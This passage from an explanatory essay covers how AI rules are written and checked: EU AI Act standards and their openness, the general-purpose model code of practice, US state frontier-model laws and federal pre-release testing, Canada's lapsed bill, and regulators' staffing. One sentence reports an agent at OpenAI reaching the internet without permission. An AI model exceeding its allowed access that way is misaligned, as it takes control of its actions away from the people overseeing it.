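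A standard could avoid part of this problem by measuring oversight through its results. The hospital would mix 100 scans that the machine is known to have misread into a doctor's normal work and count how many errors the doctor corrected. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. If the standard required a score of, say, 80 out of 100, an inspector could check a result that did not come from the maker, and the test would also expose doctors who had stopped examining the scans.

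### Who can see the standards being written

The Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they have legal effects. The ruling leaves open whether the public may also see how the standards were developed. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the AI committee, and argued that the Commission should publish the committee's minutes and its members' affiliations. The Commission replied that it did not hold a list of affiliations. It argued that drafts and minutes are not law, and that disclosing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

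The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In a letter dated 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In her final decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards properly, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. She publicised this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

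The committee's minutes would be particularly useful where a standard leaves a decision to the maker. They could show whether the committee left out acceptable risk levels because no single level suits every product, because its members couldn't agree, or because companies had argued for the freedom to set their own.

### A code for general-purpose models

A different part of the AI Act covers large language models, and the Commission had not requested any standards for them by October 2026. Companies can instead follow a voluntary code of practice. According to the Parliament's researchers, the Commission treats the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but companies that follow it are not presumed to comply with the Act.

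The code mostly regulates how companies manage risk. It asks the developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework and set the levels of risk they will accept. Under one of its commitments, a company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyzes what this commitment means legally and ends with a checklist.

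An inspector could use the checklist to find out who holds each responsibility and whether they have enough staff, money and computing power. Such a check might have helped at OpenAI, where a team saw an agent reach the internet without permission but did not understand what that meant. The inspector could not use the checklist to determine whether a model is safe to release.

The Commission has stronger powers than New York City's agency. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, how the EU was affected and what they have changed since. If the answers are unsatisfactory, it can evaluate models itself, impose fines or remove a model from the market. But three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament, warn in an open letter summarised in the same newsletter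 that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Computing power is easier to verify, because an auditor can check it against processor records.

### American laws on frontier models

American states have mostly chosen disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish catastrophic-risk plans and follow them, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee it.

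Both laws contain some duties that an inspector can check against a fixed standard. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. An inspector with access to the company's logs can compare when staff discovered an incident with when they reported it.

The duty to follow a published plan is weaker. A company that promises 1,000 hours of attempted attacks on each new model and carries out 900 has broken its plan, while a competitor that promises ten hours and carries out ten has complied. The first company's lawyers will advise it to promise less next time, even though it tested far more. Publication puts some pressure in the other direction, because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the plans and ask why one is so thin. A company can also now face a penalty for claiming to take precautions that it does not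 take.

Congress has not passed an equivalent. Transformer reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a nearly 270-page draft framework for frontier models, in June 2026. Other American legislators have considered licensing private verifiers, which would meet Just Security's test only if someone other than the developer chose what the verifiers check.

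The federal government has begun to test models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which companies give the government access up to 30 days in advance. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement works like a licensing system in practice. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

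This is the opposite of the European problem. Government testers judge companies against criteria the companies did not choose, but nobody outside the government can tell what those criteria are. A developer does not know in advance what its model has to do to pass. If the government holds back one company's model and allows a similar one, the public cannot tell whether the second was safer or its maker had better connections. Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, since a company could train its model on them. The government could still publish what it tests for and what result would lead it to object, just as driving examiners publish the list of faults without announcing the route.

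### Canada's bill

In 2022, the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27. The act would have regulated "high-impact" systems, but it defined those systems, the harms they might cause and companies' duties only in general terms. A government department would have written the detailed regulations later, without further debate in Parliament. Companies, unions, academics and civil society groups objected that they could not judge a law whose rules did not yet exist.

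The bill was still in committee in January 2025 when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and Parliament's session ended, which cancelled all unfinished government bills. Just Security says that this criticism killed the bill. The objections had helped to keep it in committee until then, but a bill with precise definitions might have been cancelled too.

The critics' complaint also applies to the AI Act, but the EU passed its law before most people noticed how much was missing. Canada's approach at least left the decisions with a public department, which would have had to publish its regulations and answer for them. The EU gave much of the drafting to private bodies whose meetings are closed.

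### Why the standards are late

Opacity does not seem to be the main cause of the delay, although the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the difficulty of finding out why a system made a decision as a reason for having the law. The quality management standard covers a company's procedures and does not depend on understanding a model, but it still came out almost a year after the second deadline. It was the first standard to be finished, and the standards on how systems behave are further behind, so opacity may well have added to the delay.

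One problem is a lack of people. Just Security notes that standards bodies often have too little money for the task. About a dozen officials reviewed every draft for the Commission in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. In a 2025 presentation to the Council of the EU, the committee's leaders asked national standards bodies to support newly appointed experts and make sure that comments were of high quality, which suggests that neither was happening reliably.

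Another is the need for 34 national members to agree, which is slow even on subjects everyone understands. The Commission has proposed faster procedures for all European standards, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

Industry influence is harder to judge. Companies that help write a standard have a reason to keep it loose. The Commission cites a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. But "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and outsiders cannot check the answers while affiliations stay secret. A headcount is also a poor guide to who does the work. In slides for a January 2026 event held by CEN-CENELEC, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) complained that only "professional" standardisers can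 afford to take part, and that it does not have 34 experts to send to the 34 national bodies that vote. The EU gives the confederation about €366,000 a year for all its standards work.

This kind of influence explains why standards are vague better than it explains why they are late. A company that wants to sell hiring software across Europe benefits from having a standard, because following it brings legal certainty, but it would prefer one that lets it choose its own limits. Companies also benefit from postponement, so some may have been in no hurry.

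Just Security emphasises the difference in vocabulary between engineers, who think about how systems fail and how to measure risk, and lawyers, who think about who is responsible and what rights people have. There is good evidence that this difference has caused delays. The Commission could have quickly adopted an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, but rejected it for the AI Act partly because it used "risk" in a fundamentally different sense. The European draft on risk management now includes a warning that it is not about risks faced by organisations. The Commission also had to explain in its request that "accuracy" means a system's ability to do its job, not the narrower statistical measure.

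Just Security proposes that lawyers and engineers draft each provision together, instead of one group writing it and the other reviewing it. The student experiment with seven drafts of a rule on explanation gives this some support, because working together exposed the ambiguity of "confidence" early. But the two students did not need agreement from 34 countries, and neither stood to gain from a vague rule.

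Under the current draft on risk management, the maker of a hiring program will decide how many qualified applicants the program may wrongly reject. Better drafting and more staff would probably have produced the standards sooner, but they would not have settled that number.

### Expertise and pay

How much technical knowledge regulators need depends on the rule. To enforce the four-fifths rule, an official needs only two lists and simple arithmetic. A shortage of machine learning researchers cannot explain why New York City's agency missed at least 16 possible violations that the comptroller's auditors found at the same companies.

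Writing a test is much more demanding. Someone judging whether a model could help to make a biological weapon, or whether a developer's test of this is any good, needs to understand both the models and the biology. AI companies compete for the same people and can offer them shares as well as salaries. Transformer reports that Britain has responded by exempting its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay. In 2025 the institute advertised research posts at up to £145,000 a year, while Anthropic advertised research posts in San Francisco starting above $300,000. The institute has still recruited people who can break the safeguards of every model they test, so matching the companies' pay is evidently not essential.

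The Commission is also building up its own staff. It used to rely heavily on outside consultants to assess standards, but has decided to review the AI standards with officials from its AI Office and its research centre. Seven officials observe the drafting committee without a vote. That is probably enough people to notice when a draft gives makers too much freedom, but far fewer than the EU would need to repeat companies' tests of their most capable models, which is the kind of checking the open letter asked for.
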